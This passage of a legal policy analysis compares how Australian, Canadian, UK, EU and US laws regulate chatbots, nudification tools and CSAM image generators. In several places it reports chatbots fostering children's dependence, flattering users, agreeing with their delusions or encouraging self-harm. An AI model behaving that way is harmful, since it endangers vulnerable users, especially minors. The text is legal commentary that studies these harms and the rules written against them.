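| Suppliers of models to other companies | Side effect of a choice | The Act makes one entity responsible for each service, which is simpler when that entity controls the whole system. |
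| Agents | Probably an accident | The rules on automated tools suit spam bots, whose owners usually know what they will post. |

Standalone chatbots are the hardest to classify. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, notes that the Online Safety Act became law nearly a year after ChatGPT's release but mainly reflects earlier concerns. Lord Parkinson's 2023 letter shows that ministers had considered machine-generated content and decided to exclude some of it. Yet when peers later asked about chatbots, Lord Hanson said the "vast majority" were covered, according to Parallel Parliament. Ministers probably did not expect the exclusion to cover products that children would use for advice and company.

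The equivalent gaps in the Digital Services Act are easier to explain as accidents, because the EU finished the law before ChatGPT's release. The Act's broad duty to assess harm to wellbeing suits chatbots better than many of the UK's content rules do, even though the EU wrote it mainly with platforms and search engines in mind.

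## How do Australia and Canada write AI services into online safety law?

Australia has regulated some generative AI services by name since December 2024, when a standard from its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, took effect. In November 2026, its Parliament passed a general duty of care that covers AI chatbots along with social media, games and app stores. Canada's government introduced a bill in June 2026 that would regulate social media and chatbots together.

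### Testing duties since 2024

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 sorts online businesses into types, such as social media services and search engines. One type, the designated internet service, includes most websites and apps that do not fit elsewhere. *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026), an issues paper the Australian Government published in May, notes that many generative AI services already belong to this type. A standalone chatbot can qualify because the type covers services that let people access material online, whether or not another user supplied it.

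Under the 2021 Act, industry bodies draft codes for each type of service, and the Commissioner can impose a binding standard if a code is inadequate. The Commissioner did so for designated internet services in 2024. The standard covers the most serious material, including CSAM and content that promotes terrorism, and has specific rules for two kinds of AI business.

A "high impact generative AI" service, such as a "nudify" app, is broadly one whose safeguards leave more than a negligible risk that people will use it to generate pornography or more harmful material. The provider must assess the risk, test its model regularly, and adjust the model or its safeguards when tests find a problem. These obligations concern the model itself and apply even if nobody shares what it produces.

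A "model distribution platform" is a site where people download models. It generates nothing itself, so its duties resemble those of a host. For instance, it must have and enforce terms that forbid using the models to make CSAM.

Australia's generative AI category depends partly on how well a service's safeguards work, which gives companies a useful incentive. To leave the category, a company has to make its service less likely to produce the material, whereas it may be able to leave the scope of the UK's Online Safety Act just by removing a group chat.

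In September 2025, the Commissioner formally warned a British company whose nudify services people had used to make sexual images of Australian schoolchildren. The company blocked Australian users that November. After the Commissioner raised concerns about models that people had used to make CSAM, Hugging Face, a large model-sharing site, changed its terms to require people who upload models to reduce the risk of such misuse. But the nudify tools remained available in other countries, and changing the terms does not remove copies of models that people have already downloaded.

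A later set of codes, in force since March 2026, covers material that is legal for adults but unsuitable for children. It requires providers of companion chatbots to keep children away from sexually explicit conversations and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, including by checking ages. Like the UK's duties to children, the codes apply to specific kinds of content, so they do little about dependence that builds up over many harmless messages.

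### How the duty of care bill changed

The Australian government published a draft of its Digital Duty of Care bill on 8 September 2026 and introduced the bill on 15 October. The opposition Coalition refused to support it, so the governing Labor Party needed the Greens' votes in the Senate. Labor agreed to let people sue companies directly in exchange for those votes, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). The bill passed on 25 November by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives (Faisal, *Australia Passes Digital Duty of Care Law*, 2026).

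The table shows the changes that matter most for chatbots.

| Subject | September draft | Law as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Ensure" a safe online environment, so far as reasonably practicable | Take "appropriate action" towards one, so far as reasonably practicable |
| AI services | Services that let users generate material with AI and share it through another listed service | Services that use an internet connection to generate material with AI |
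| Simulated intimacy | No specific mention | On the list of harms, after an amendment in the House |
| Maximum fine for a company | A$109.2 million | A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger |
| Right to sue | No general right | Individuals and groups can sue |

The original fine was set in the penalty units used in Australian law. The draft allowed 60,000 units, or A$21.84 million at the value of A$364 per unit given by the law firm Lander & Rogers. Courts can normally fine a company five times the amount set for an individual, which produces the A$109.2 million that *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill for online platforms*, published by Telecompaper, reports. The 5% alternative is higher only for companies with revenue above about A$2.2 billion. It will matter to Google and Meta but not to a small companion app, which may be worth less than A$109.2 million.

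The duty and the right to sue begin 12 months after Royal Assent, which would be late November 2027 at the earliest. Under the draft, the existing codes and standards lapse on the same day. The law firm Mallesons, in *Digital duty of care* (2026), also expected the new regime to replace them. Australia would then lose its explicit rule that certain providers must test their models, and would rely on a general duty to achieve the same effect.

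### Which AI services does it cover?

The wording on AI services changed in an important way. The September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), covered a service that let users generate material with AI only if it also let them share that material through a social network, website or other listed service. This resembled the UK's user-to-user test, and the provider of a companion app with no sharing function could have argued that the clause did not apply. The app might still have counted as a designated internet service, but the AI clause would then have added little.

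The final law appears to have dropped the condition. *Australia chatbot liability* (2026), a Called It news article based on CryptoSlate's reading of the bill, reports that section 28D covers services that use an internet connection to generate material with AI. Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* also lists AI chatbot providers among those with duties.

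This wording covers the fitness chatbot in the earlier example from the day it launches, whether or not it searches the web or offers group chats. It also covers Replika, the separate Grok app and an image generator whose users never post anything. A site where people upload open-weight models does not generate material itself, but it can be covered as a host or a designated internet service. Only a person who runs a downloaded model at home is clearly not covered.

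The September draft also placed the duty on both whoever provides a service and whoever can control it day to day. This suits chatbots better than the UK's rule that each service has one provider. If a small company builds a companion app on a licensed model, the company is clearly responsible for the app. The model's supplier may also be responsible if access through a developer interface counts as a service that generates material. The supplier could argue, however, that its customer is a business and that it has no control over the app.

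### What the duty requires

The September draft describes a safe online environment in detail, although Parliament later reworded and renumbered parts of it. People of all ages must be protected from "seriously harmful material and conduct", including CSAM, grooming, threats of violence, support for terrorist organisations, instructions for crimes, and material that encourages suicide or self-harm. Children must also be protected from pornography, bullying, dangerous stunts, and material that encourages or gives instructions for disordered eating.

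A plan to live on 500 calories a day would probably come under disordered eating, so the company behind the fitness chatbot would have to take steps to stop it reaching a 15-year-old. This duty would apply even though the model, rather than a user, wrote the plan.

Most of these definitions also avoid the UK's problem of having to establish a mental element, such as intent, when a machine produced the material. For example, the Australian draft covers material that encourages suicide, whether or not anyone intended it to. A few entries keep a mental element, including one for material "intended to cause serious harm" by menacing or harassing someone, and these would be awkward to apply to a model.

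Under the draft, harm can come from "any combination of material and conduct". This wording was presumably useful for pile-ons on social media, in which each post is mild but hundreds arrive at once. It applies equally to the earlier example of a teenager whose separate questions about food add up to a way of hiding an eating disorder. A provider that only checked answers individually might therefore breach the duty.

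Another clause excludes lawful communications "occurring in private solely between consenting adults". It protects private messages, but it would not cover a chatbot's answers, because a conversation with a chatbot involves only one adult.

Providers must assess risks in writing at least once a year, and before any change that could introduce new risks. Replacing the model behind a chatbot would very likely count as such a change. The draft lets the Commissioner specify the "standards, benchmarks or other metrics" for these assessments, which could include tests on models much like those in the expiring standard. Without specified metrics, a company could formally meet the duty by writing a few pages about its filters.

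The provider has to do only what is reasonably practicable. The draft lists the factors to weigh: how likely and how serious the harm is, what the provider knows or ought to know, which remedies exist, and whether their cost or their effect on privacy is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Australian workplace safety law uses almost the same test, so courts have long experience applying it. The test also depends on what each business can control, so a small company that cannot retrain its licensed model might instead have to add a filter or choose another supplier.

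The part on design features fits chatbots less well, because the draft's examples come from social media: recommendation systems, endless feeds, counts of likes and followers, and posts that disappear. None of them covers a chatbot that remembers a user's troubles or ends every answer with a new question. The list is not exhaustive, so the Commissioner could argue that such features count. The draft also defines an endless feed to include one that grows "in response to the end-user's input", which could also describe a chat, although few people would call a conversation a feed.

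The draft protected only children from harmful design features. Called It reports that the communications department describes the final duty more broadly, as a duty to make sure that a service's own features do not cause harm. If that wording covers adults, it may help someone whose delusions grow because a chatbot keeps agreeing, a harm that is not on the list for adults. That would depend largely on whether a tendency to agree counts as a feature of the service or simply as the way its model writes.

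A separate part of the draft targets nudify tools. The Commissioner could order app stores and search engines to remove an app or website within 24 hours if its makers designed it mainly to generate fake nude images, or if people mainly use it for that. This power would start the day after Royal Assent, a year before the duty of care. It probably would not have applied to Grok, which people also use for many other things.

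### Simulated intimacy

On 28 October the House accepted an amendment from Kate Chaney, an independent member, that added a chatbot behaviour to the list of harms. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), which quotes the Guardian, the amendment covers "material or conduct that simulates emotional intimacy" if it also encourages or fosters a child's dependence on it in place of human relationships. The changes reported from the Senate concerned lawsuits and fines, so this amendment probably survived. The day before the vote, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said stories of people who call a chatbot their best friend should be "a huge wake up call" for members of parliament.

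Both conditions, simulated intimacy and a child's dependence, have to be met. A chatbot that plays an affectionate grandmother in a story simulates intimacy but does not obviously make a child dependent, while a homework assistant might make a child dependent without showing affection. As Telecompaper points out, the amendment does not stop children from using chatbots. It therefore regulates the model's behaviour more closely than the UK's planned age limits and breaks would.

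Telecompaper describes the amendment as aimed at chatbots "designed to" simulate intimacy, but the wording that Bot Mutiny quotes has no such limit. That limit could decide many cases, because it would mainly confine the clause to apps sold as companions. If only the effect matters, the clause also covers a general assistant that tells a lonely 12-year-old it missed her, even though its developer never planned for it to say so.

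It will be hard to show that a particular chatbot fosters dependence, because dependence is a fact about the child and the evidence for it may take months to appear. The words "encourages or fosters" help, because a regulator can examine what the chatbot does without waiting for a child to come to harm. Testers could do this using accounts for fictional teenagers, as Ofcom plans to do. The bill may make such testing easier, since the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) lists "sock puppet identities", or fictional accounts, among the bill's provisions on research.

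### Suing a chatbot company

The right to sue could matter as much as the fines, because families can sue without waiting for the Commissioner to act. Called It reports that a claimant must prove that the provider failed in its duty and that the failure substantially contributed to the claimant's harm. Courts can award damages, including for emotional distress, or order a company to change what it does or to apologize. A claim must begin by the person's 21st birthday or within six years of the harm, whichever is later, so someone harmed at 10 would have 11 years to sue.

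An Australian claimant could largely avoid the disputes about protected speech and product liability in the American case over Sewell Setzer's death, because the duty applies to the service whether a person or an AI wrote the words.

A case may still be difficult to win. According to Called It, the government's explanatory memorandum says that one harmful interaction does not by itself prove a breach. That is reasonable, since even a well-tested model sometimes fails. But it means a grieving family has to show what was wrong with the company's precautions, and most of the evidence will be in the company's own test results and risk assessments. The family also has to prove causation, which is hard if the person was already unwell when the conversations began.

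### Criticisms

Critics disagree about whether the law does too much or too little. There are general objections about free speech, and Senator Sarah Henderson, the Coalition's communications spokesperson, called the law vague and said it relied on "undefined concepts of harm", according to Information Age. Her criticism is only partly fair, because the September draft defined harm at length. But parts of that definition are loose, such as the part covering anything that "could inflict serious harm to a child". A cautious chatbot company might respond by refusing to discuss eating disorders with teenagers at all, even those looking for help.

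Parliament seems to have dealt with some of this. The Senate committee's report discusses exclusions from the harm definitions, including for material about public health and harm reduction, material in the public interest and religious material. The September definitions did not contain these exclusions. An exclusion for harm reduction could protect a chatbot that explains how to recognise an overdose, though its provider would still have to judge when advice becomes encouragement.

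The Liberal Party, the larger part of the Coalition, objected to the minister's powers in *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*. The draft let the minister add kinds of harm by instrument, without a new Act, and exempt services that pose little risk or have few Australian users in the same way. Either house of the Australian Parliament can usually strike down such an instrument, but only after the minister has made it. The UK's section 216A raises a similar concern about ministerial discretion.

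The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argued in *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications* (Johnson and Ambrose, 2026) that broad definitions make compliance harder, that the enforcement powers threaten encryption, and that private claims lead to frivolous lawsuits. The encryption argument applies mainly to messaging apps. The argument about lawsuits is stronger, because although the requirement to prove a substantial contribution to harm should eventually defeat weak claims, a small company may not be able to afford a defence until then.

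UTS (2026) found the September draft narrower than the EU's Digital Services Act, with little to suggest that the duty would cover risks to democracy, elections, media freedom or fundamental rights. If ChatGPT gave thousands of voters the wrong polling date, OpenAI might have to treat that as a systemic risk in the EU, but it would probably not count as a harm under the Australian draft.

The government's main defence is that the older rules were outdated. The Office of Impact Analysis, in *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026), cites an official review which concluded that the 2021 Act had not kept pace with rapid changes online. That is a good argument for new duties but a weaker one for repealing the standard on generative AI, which was less than two years old when the bill passed.

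### Canada's Bill C-34

On 10 June 2026, the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would create a Digital Safety Act and a Digital Safety Commission. *Canada's social media ban also takes aim at AI chatbots* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would bar under-16s from social media but exempt platforms that prove they meet strong safety standards. Unlike a simple ban, this gives companies an incentive to redesign their services rather than only keep children out.

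The bill puts AI chatbot services in their own category, alongside social media. Their operators would have a duty to act responsibly and would need crisis protocols, which are set procedures for dangerous situations. The typical case is a user who says they want to die. Notice and takedown would not help that person, because the dangerous message is their own and what matters is how the model replies.

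The duty to act responsibly comes from an earlier bill, C-63, which the previous government introduced in 2024 and which lapsed in January 2025. That bill covered only social media. It required operators to reduce the risk that users would encounter harmful content, but expressly did not require them to search for it proactively. A similar exemption for chatbots would need careful wording, because a crisis protocol can hardly work unless software examines what the user has typed.

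Bill C-34 does not appear to have become law by early December. On 19 October the government tabled a statement on how the bill affects constitutional rights. The rights at stake listed in the Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) include freedom of expression, liberty, protection from unreasonable searches, the rights of people charged with offences, and equality. The department stresses that such a statement is not a legal opinion on whether a bill is constitutional, so a court could still strike down parts of Bill C-34.

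### What naming AI services changes

Australia's rules cover the whole chatbot, including answers the model writes from its weights alone, which the EU's designation of ChatGPT may not cover. The Australian regulator will therefore not have to decide whether a chatbot is a search engine, as the European Commission did, or whether a model's reply counts as something a user posted, as Ofcom did with character sites. A company will also not be able to avoid the rules by leaving out a search function.

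New disputes will replace the old ones and will differ between the two countries. Australia puts AI services on a long list of online services and gives them all the same basic duty. X must therefore take appropriate action whether Grok inside X is a chatbot or part of a social network. But this breadth causes the same problem as section 216A's definition of an AI service. Unless the minister exempts them, providers of photo editors and translation tools may have to write annual risk assessments for products that pose hardly any risk.

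A separate category like Canada's lets lawmakers write duties that suit chatbots, such as crisis protocols, without imposing them on every website. But the definition of that category then matters more. A shop's customer service bot, a talking character in a video game and an AI summary above a list of search results all answer people in conversational language, and it is not obvious that all three need a plan for suicidal users. If the definition leaves some of them out, companies will again have a reason to design their products to fall outside it.

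## Which laws put duties on the model or tool itself?

Australia and Canada bring AI services into laws that also cover social networks. Lawmakers can instead put duties on whoever makes or supplies an AI tool, whether or not it resembles a platform or a search engine. The UK has done this with two criminal offences for image generators, the EU with its AI Act, and several American states with laws on companion chatbots. These laws cover some services that the Online Safety Act and the Digital Services Act leave out, but most deal with only one kind of tool or harm.

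### Generators of child abuse images

AI-generated CSAM was already illegal to make, possess or share in the UK, but a model built to produce it was not. According to the Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders further train ordinary image models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sometimes sell the resulting models. The Internet Watch Foundation found one web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

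Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" for use in creating CSAM. A thing can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form", so the offence, unlike online safety law, covers a file of model weights on a home computer. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The Act creates matching offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland, but none of the three had come into force by July 2026.

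A prosecutor must show that someone made or adapted the tool to generate abuse images, but not that anyone has used it to do so. This requirement excludes a general-purpose model that produces such images only when a user gets round its safeguards. The Home Office states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". A developer who carelessly leaves abuse images in its training data is therefore unlikely to be prosecuted under this section.

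Websites that host models have a defence if they did not know what a user had uploaded and removed it promptly once they found out. Notice and takedown works badly for a chatbot's answers, but it works better for uploaded models because the illegal item is a file with a fixed address.

### Nudification tools

The offence for intimate images of adults is broader in one respect. Under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a person commits an offence by making, adapting, supplying or offering a tool for use as a generator of fake intimate images. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the tool was made, adapted, supplied or offered for that use. A company that advertises an app with before-and-after pictures of undressed women cannot escape liability by adding a disclaimer.

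The prosecution does not have to prove that the person in any image refused consent, but the supplier has a defence if it can prove that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from making such images without consent. This is close to a duty on the model itself, because for an image generator those steps would probably include refusal training, filters and tests of both. The maximum sentence is three years, and directors who consented to the offence or connived in it can also be guilty.

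The offence took effect on 29 June 2026, too late for the Grok images of January, and it is doubtful whether it would have covered them anyway. Grok writes text and makes pictures of all kinds, so xAI could argue that it supplied a general tool. But "all the circumstances" might include what a company learns after launch. If a company can see that people are using a photo-editing feature mainly to undress women and keeps offering it unchanged, a jury might conclude that the company is now supplying the feature for that purpose. No court appears to have ruled on this.

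Jurisdiction is another difficulty. The section expressly covers acts abroad by UK nationals and UK organisations, but has no similar provision for foreign companies. Prosecutors could argue that an American company supplies a tool in England by offering it to people there, but they would still have to bring the company or its managers before an English court.

The Lords also wanted to make it a crime to possess nudification software. MPs refused, saying that the supply offence and the Online Safety Act together amounted to "an effective ban", according to UK Parliament's *Marshalled List of Motions and Amendments*. According to Parallel Parliament, the minister Sarah Jones added that people mostly use these tools online and do not keep copies. Her argument relied partly on the power in section 216A, which has not yet been used. It also hardly applies to people who run an open-weight model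 at home, who commit no offence until they request or create an image.

The duty in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* to take down reported intimate images within 48 hours also came into force on 29 June.

### Permission to test, without a duty

A developer that tests whether its model can produce CSAM risks breaking the law, because a successful test creates an illegal image. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. They can attach conditions to an authorisation and withdraw it. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* says AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation could become authorised testers.

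The defence can cover a long list of offences, including possessing a child abuse image generator and creating fake intimate images, but the list omits the new offence of making or supplying a nudification tool. This matters little to a tester who only examines such a tool, since possessing one is legal. But a researcher who adapts a model to see how easily it can be made to undress people might have to rely on the "all reasonable steps" defence instead. Ministers can add the offence to the list by regulations.

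The UK's plan to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery allows companies to test AI systems but does not require them to. The companies most likely to apply for permission are those that already take the problem seriously. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said the plan would ensure that child safety is "designed into AI systems, not bolted on as an afterthought", according to BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. That overstates an optional measure. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the plan but said testing should be mandatory.

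An amendment from Baroness Kidron in the House of Lords, printed in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*, would have required every provider of an online service, including generative AI, to assess how likely people were to use the service to make CSAM. Providers regulated under the Online Safety Act would have had to report any risk to Ofcom within two working days and then agree on steps to reduce it. The final section 72 contains no such duty.

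### The chatbot offence that did not become law

Kidron's wider amendments, which the Lords approved on 18 March 2026, would have made it a crime to create or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. Law firms have since given conflicting accounts of whether this offence became law. Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* and Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* both describe it as part of the Act. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), published in June, treats it as a proposal that MPs have yet to consider.

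All three are wrong, because MPs rejected the offence on 14 April, as Figueiredo's *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal* (2026) reported the next day. MPs instead proposed requiring ministers to report on their progress towards regulations. On 16 April, Kidron asked the Lords to insist on the original amendments and lost by 121 votes to 115, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). The bill became law on 29 April, and section 249 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains the reporting duty in the same words MPs had proposed. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) correctly reported that day that chatbots "are set to be" brought under the rules on illegal content.

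The rejected text is the most detailed attempt so far to write criminal duties for chatbots in the UK. The version that UK Parliament published covered illegal content shown to anyone and, for users under 18, content harmful to children. It also covered designs that had "the intent or effect" of coercively prolonging a child's use, so it would have applied to some conversations in which no single message breaks a rule. Suppliers would have faced up to five years in prison.

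On its face, a single prohibited answer was enough for the main offence, even if nobody intended it. A supplier could defend itself by proving it had taken reasonable steps, written a risk assessment and given users a way to report bad answers. Suppliers committed separate offences if they failed to assess or reduce the risks, though such failures can be matters of degree. The assessment had to include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. For companion chatbots, it also had to consider flattery and emotional manipulation.

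Some of the drafting was poor. One clause required companies to ensure that companion chatbots suggested users should have no other relationships, presumably the opposite of what Kidron meant. Another used criminal law to require chatbots to send users who ask about health to the relevant NHS page. The government could have fixed these faults, but they illustrate the risk of putting detailed design rules into a criminal statute that only Parliament can correct.

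American prosecutors are trying to apply existing criminal law instead. RPC reports that Florida has opened an investigation into whether OpenAI is criminally liable for information ChatGPT gave the Florida State University attacker. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said that if the bot were a person, it would face charges as a principal. Prosecutors would still need to show that someone at the company had the required state of mind.

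### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, works more like product safety law. It puts duties on companies that place AI systems and models on the EU market, and on organisations that use them professionally. Four parts of it matter most here.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models (models that can do many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Grok) to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds stricter duties for the most capable models. The Act presumes a model is one of these if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic steps of arithmetic. Providers of these models must run and document adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.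 The European Commission has been able to enforce all these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These duties apply to a model wherever people use it, so a supplier cannot avoid them by reaching users through many small apps. The same testing duties apply to open-weight models above the threshold.

However, the AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently from the Digital Services Act, to mean large-scale harm from a model's most advanced capabilities. The EU's 2025 code of practice for these providers focuses on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation at scale. A provider could follow the code carefully and still do little to stop its model from giving a 15-year-old a harmful diet plan.

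Article 50's labelling rules began to apply in August 2026, with a short extension for generators already on the market. A provider must tell people that they are talking to an AI unless this is obvious, and must mark generated text, sound and pictures in a form that software can detect. An organisation that publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one. Labels help against deception, but they don't help a woman whose colleagues already know that a naked picture of her is fake.

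Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned some uses of AI outright, including systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities such as a person's age, in ways that distort behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A standalone companion app that keeps telling a lonely 14-year-old "No one else will understand" could break this rule, even though the Digital Services Act barely applies to such apps. But the regulator would have to prove both the distortion and the likely harm, which raises much the same evidence problems as Australia's rule on simulated intimacy.

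A 2026 amendment to the AI Act added a ban on AI systems that make CSAM or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It took effect at the beginning of December. Under the text that EU negotiators agreed in May, a company breaks the ban if it markets a system for making such images, or one without reasonable safeguards against them. The safeguards rule covers general-purpose generators more clearly than the UK offence does, because it doesn't depend on the tool's purpose. The Act does not regulate people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a man who makes a fake nude of a colleague at home is a matter for national criminal law.

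### When a model sits inside a designated service

ChatGPT is both a product built on a general-purpose model and a designated search engine, so two sets of EU risk duties can apply to it. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, the Digital Services Act's risk-management rules apply when a model is embedded in a very large platform or search engine. If the provider follows those rules, the EU presumes that it has met the corresponding duties in the AI Act, unless the model creates significant systemic risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover.

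OpenAI would therefore assess the risks that ChatGPT's search function poses to elections or to minors mainly under the Digital Services Act. That Act does not cover the risk that the model could help someone evade human control of AI systems, so the AI Act would still govern that risk. The labelling rules and the ban on intimate images are not risk-management duties, so they should apply in either case.

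The presumption appears in a recital, which guides interpretation but cannot by itself cancel a duty in the articles. It also refers to models embedded in a designated service, but OpenAI sells access to the same models to thousands of other businesses. Regulators would learn little about how a model behaves in another company's companion app from an assessment of how ChatGPT answers election questions. If the designation covers only ChatGPT's search function, the presumption may not extend to the rest of ChatGPT either.

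Combining the AI Act with the Digital Services Act helps most with a product like Grok, because the AI Act's ban applies to the separate app whether or not the app counts as a "related system" of X under the Digital Services Act. The AI Act leaves the Digital Services Act's safe harbours unchanged, so it does not settle who must compensate the people in the pictures.

### A product law for the UK?

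The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The committee wants a bill that sorts AI systems by risk, and a regulator that can take systems off the market. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. Everyone in the supply chain, including the developer, would have to carry out due diligence suited to their role.

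That last proposal would help where a small company builds an app on a licensed model. The committee's plan could make the supplier responsible for the model and the app company responsible for its age checks. Prior approval would also go further than anything in the Online Safety Act.

The committee did not draft clauses, and it is unclear which risk category chatbots would fall into. Rijo lists shopping, planning social events and simple administrative tasks as examples of low-risk uses. A general-purpose chatbot does all of those, but it may also talk to a suicidal teenager. If the category depends on what a system can do, nearly every chatbot might need approval, but if it depends on what the company advertises, a company could avoid approval by describing its companion app as a planner. The government promised a law on the most powerful models in July 2024 but had not introduced a bill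 by the time of the report.

### California's companion chatbot law

American states have mostly regulated one product at a time. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in the state. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition depends on what the chatbot can do, so a general assistant that remembers earlier conversations may qualify. The law excludes customer service bots, and also video game characters that talk only about the game and cannot discuss subjects such as self-harm.

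In California, the operator of a companion chatbot may not let it talk to users without a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The operator must publish details of the protocol, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the app must also display a reminder after three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing known minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

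From July 2027, operators must also send California's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report on their protocols and the number of crisis referrals they made. A person injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Such a suit avoids the question of whether a chatbot is a product, which made Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI uncertain.

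Fewer failures count as breaches than the law's purpose suggests. An operator clearly breaks the law if it has no protocol or leaves out a notice. If the operator has a protocol and the chatbot still encourages the teenager to die, the family would have to argue that this failure shows the protocol does not meet the standard. The law imposes no general duty to test the model and does not prohibit a chatbot from making a child dependent on it. The duties to minors depend on what the operator knows, so a company that never asks users their age may avoid some of these duties.

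Assembly Bill 1064, a stricter Californian bill, would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, among other things. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 243 but vetoed this bill the same day because he feared it could amount to a ban on children's use of such tools. His objection has some force, since almost any language model can give a harmful answer if someone tries hard enough.

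### Other American laws and bills

New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025, also requires a suicide protocol and regular reminders that the chatbot is not human. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, so families cannot sue under it, though they can under California's law.

Washington State's House Bill 2225, which passed in 2026 and takes effect in January 2027, does more to address harm that builds up over time. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent their chatbots from using manipulative engagement techniques on minors, such as encouraging a child to rely only on the chatbot or expressing distress when the child wants to leave. Because this rule concerns what the model writes, a tester can check for these techniques with a fictional account.

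US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. As introduced, the bill would require chatbot companies to verify every user's age and would ban AI companions for minors. It would also make it a crime to supply a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it encourages suicide or solicits sexual conduct from minors, with fines of up to $100,000. The Lords' amendment did not require proof of knowledge or recklessness. Under the GUARD Act, a prosecutor would have to show what the company knew about its chatbot, which is easier than proving an intention behind a particular answer.

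### The duties compared

| Law or proposal | Who holds the duty | When it applies | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK offence: child abuse image generators (not in force by July 2026) | Anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies one | Before any image exists | Having or supplying a tool made or adapted for this use |
| UK offence: nudification tools | Anyone who makes, adapts or supplies one | Before any image exists | Supplying the tool without taking all reasonable steps against misuse |
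| Lords' chatbot offence (rejected) | Anyone who creates or supplies a chatbot | Before release and during use | A prohibited answer, or a failure to assess or reduce risk |
| AI Act: most capable models | The model's provider | Before release and afterwards | Inadequate testing, risk reduction, security or incident reports |
| AI Act: labelling | Providers, and organisations that publish deepfakes | During use | A missing label or disclosure |
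| AI Act: intimate images and CSAM | Providers and professional users | From the day the system is on the market | Marketing a system for this purpose or without reasonable safeguards, or using one to make such images |
| UK human rights committee's proposal | Everyone in the supply chain | Before release and during use | Lack of approval or due diligence |
| California's Senate Bill 243 | The chatbot's operator | Before and during conversations | No protocol, notice or reasonable measures |

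None of these duties begins only after harm, although a Californian family can sue only once somebody has been injured.

### Regulate the tool or extend platform law?

The argument for regulating the tool is mainly that safeguards should be in place before harm occurs. Caroline Dinenage, a Conservative MP, told the Commons that nobody waits for a plane to crash before thinking about its safety features, according to Parallel Parliament. She called the government's approach too narrow because it concentrated on taking down illegal content. That was a fair response to Jones, who had described the plan as making chatbots "proactively remove" such content, but it is less fair to section 216A, which lets ministers require risk assessments and preventive measures.

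Aircraft are also easier to certify than chatbots, because an engineer knows what a plane is for and can specify the conditions it must survive. A chatbot company cannot list every conversation in advance. RPC asks how far anyone can reasonably expect companies to foresee what their technology will do. The maker of a nudification app can easily foresee the harm, because it is the app's purpose. For a general chatbot, the law has to define a reasonable level of care, and a regulator can revise that standard more easily than a criminal court can.

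Jones relied partly on that point. She told MPs that regulation was more effective and proportionate than criminal law, and that the Online Safety Act already applied to companies abroad. She also said the Lords' offence would not have covered image generators or talking AI toys. The amendment defined a chatbot as a system that mimics a human or human conversation, so she was right about image generators that don't hold conversations, but a talking toy seems to fit the definition.

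Extending platform law also has a practical advantage, because Ofcom already has investigators, powers to demand information and a list of the harms it must address. A new AI regulator would need years to build the same. One regulator could also follow a fake image from the generator to the social network where someone posts it. But Ofcom could still do little about a model that someone runs at home, whereas a person who possesses a child abuse image generator can be prosecuted for having it if the police find the computer.

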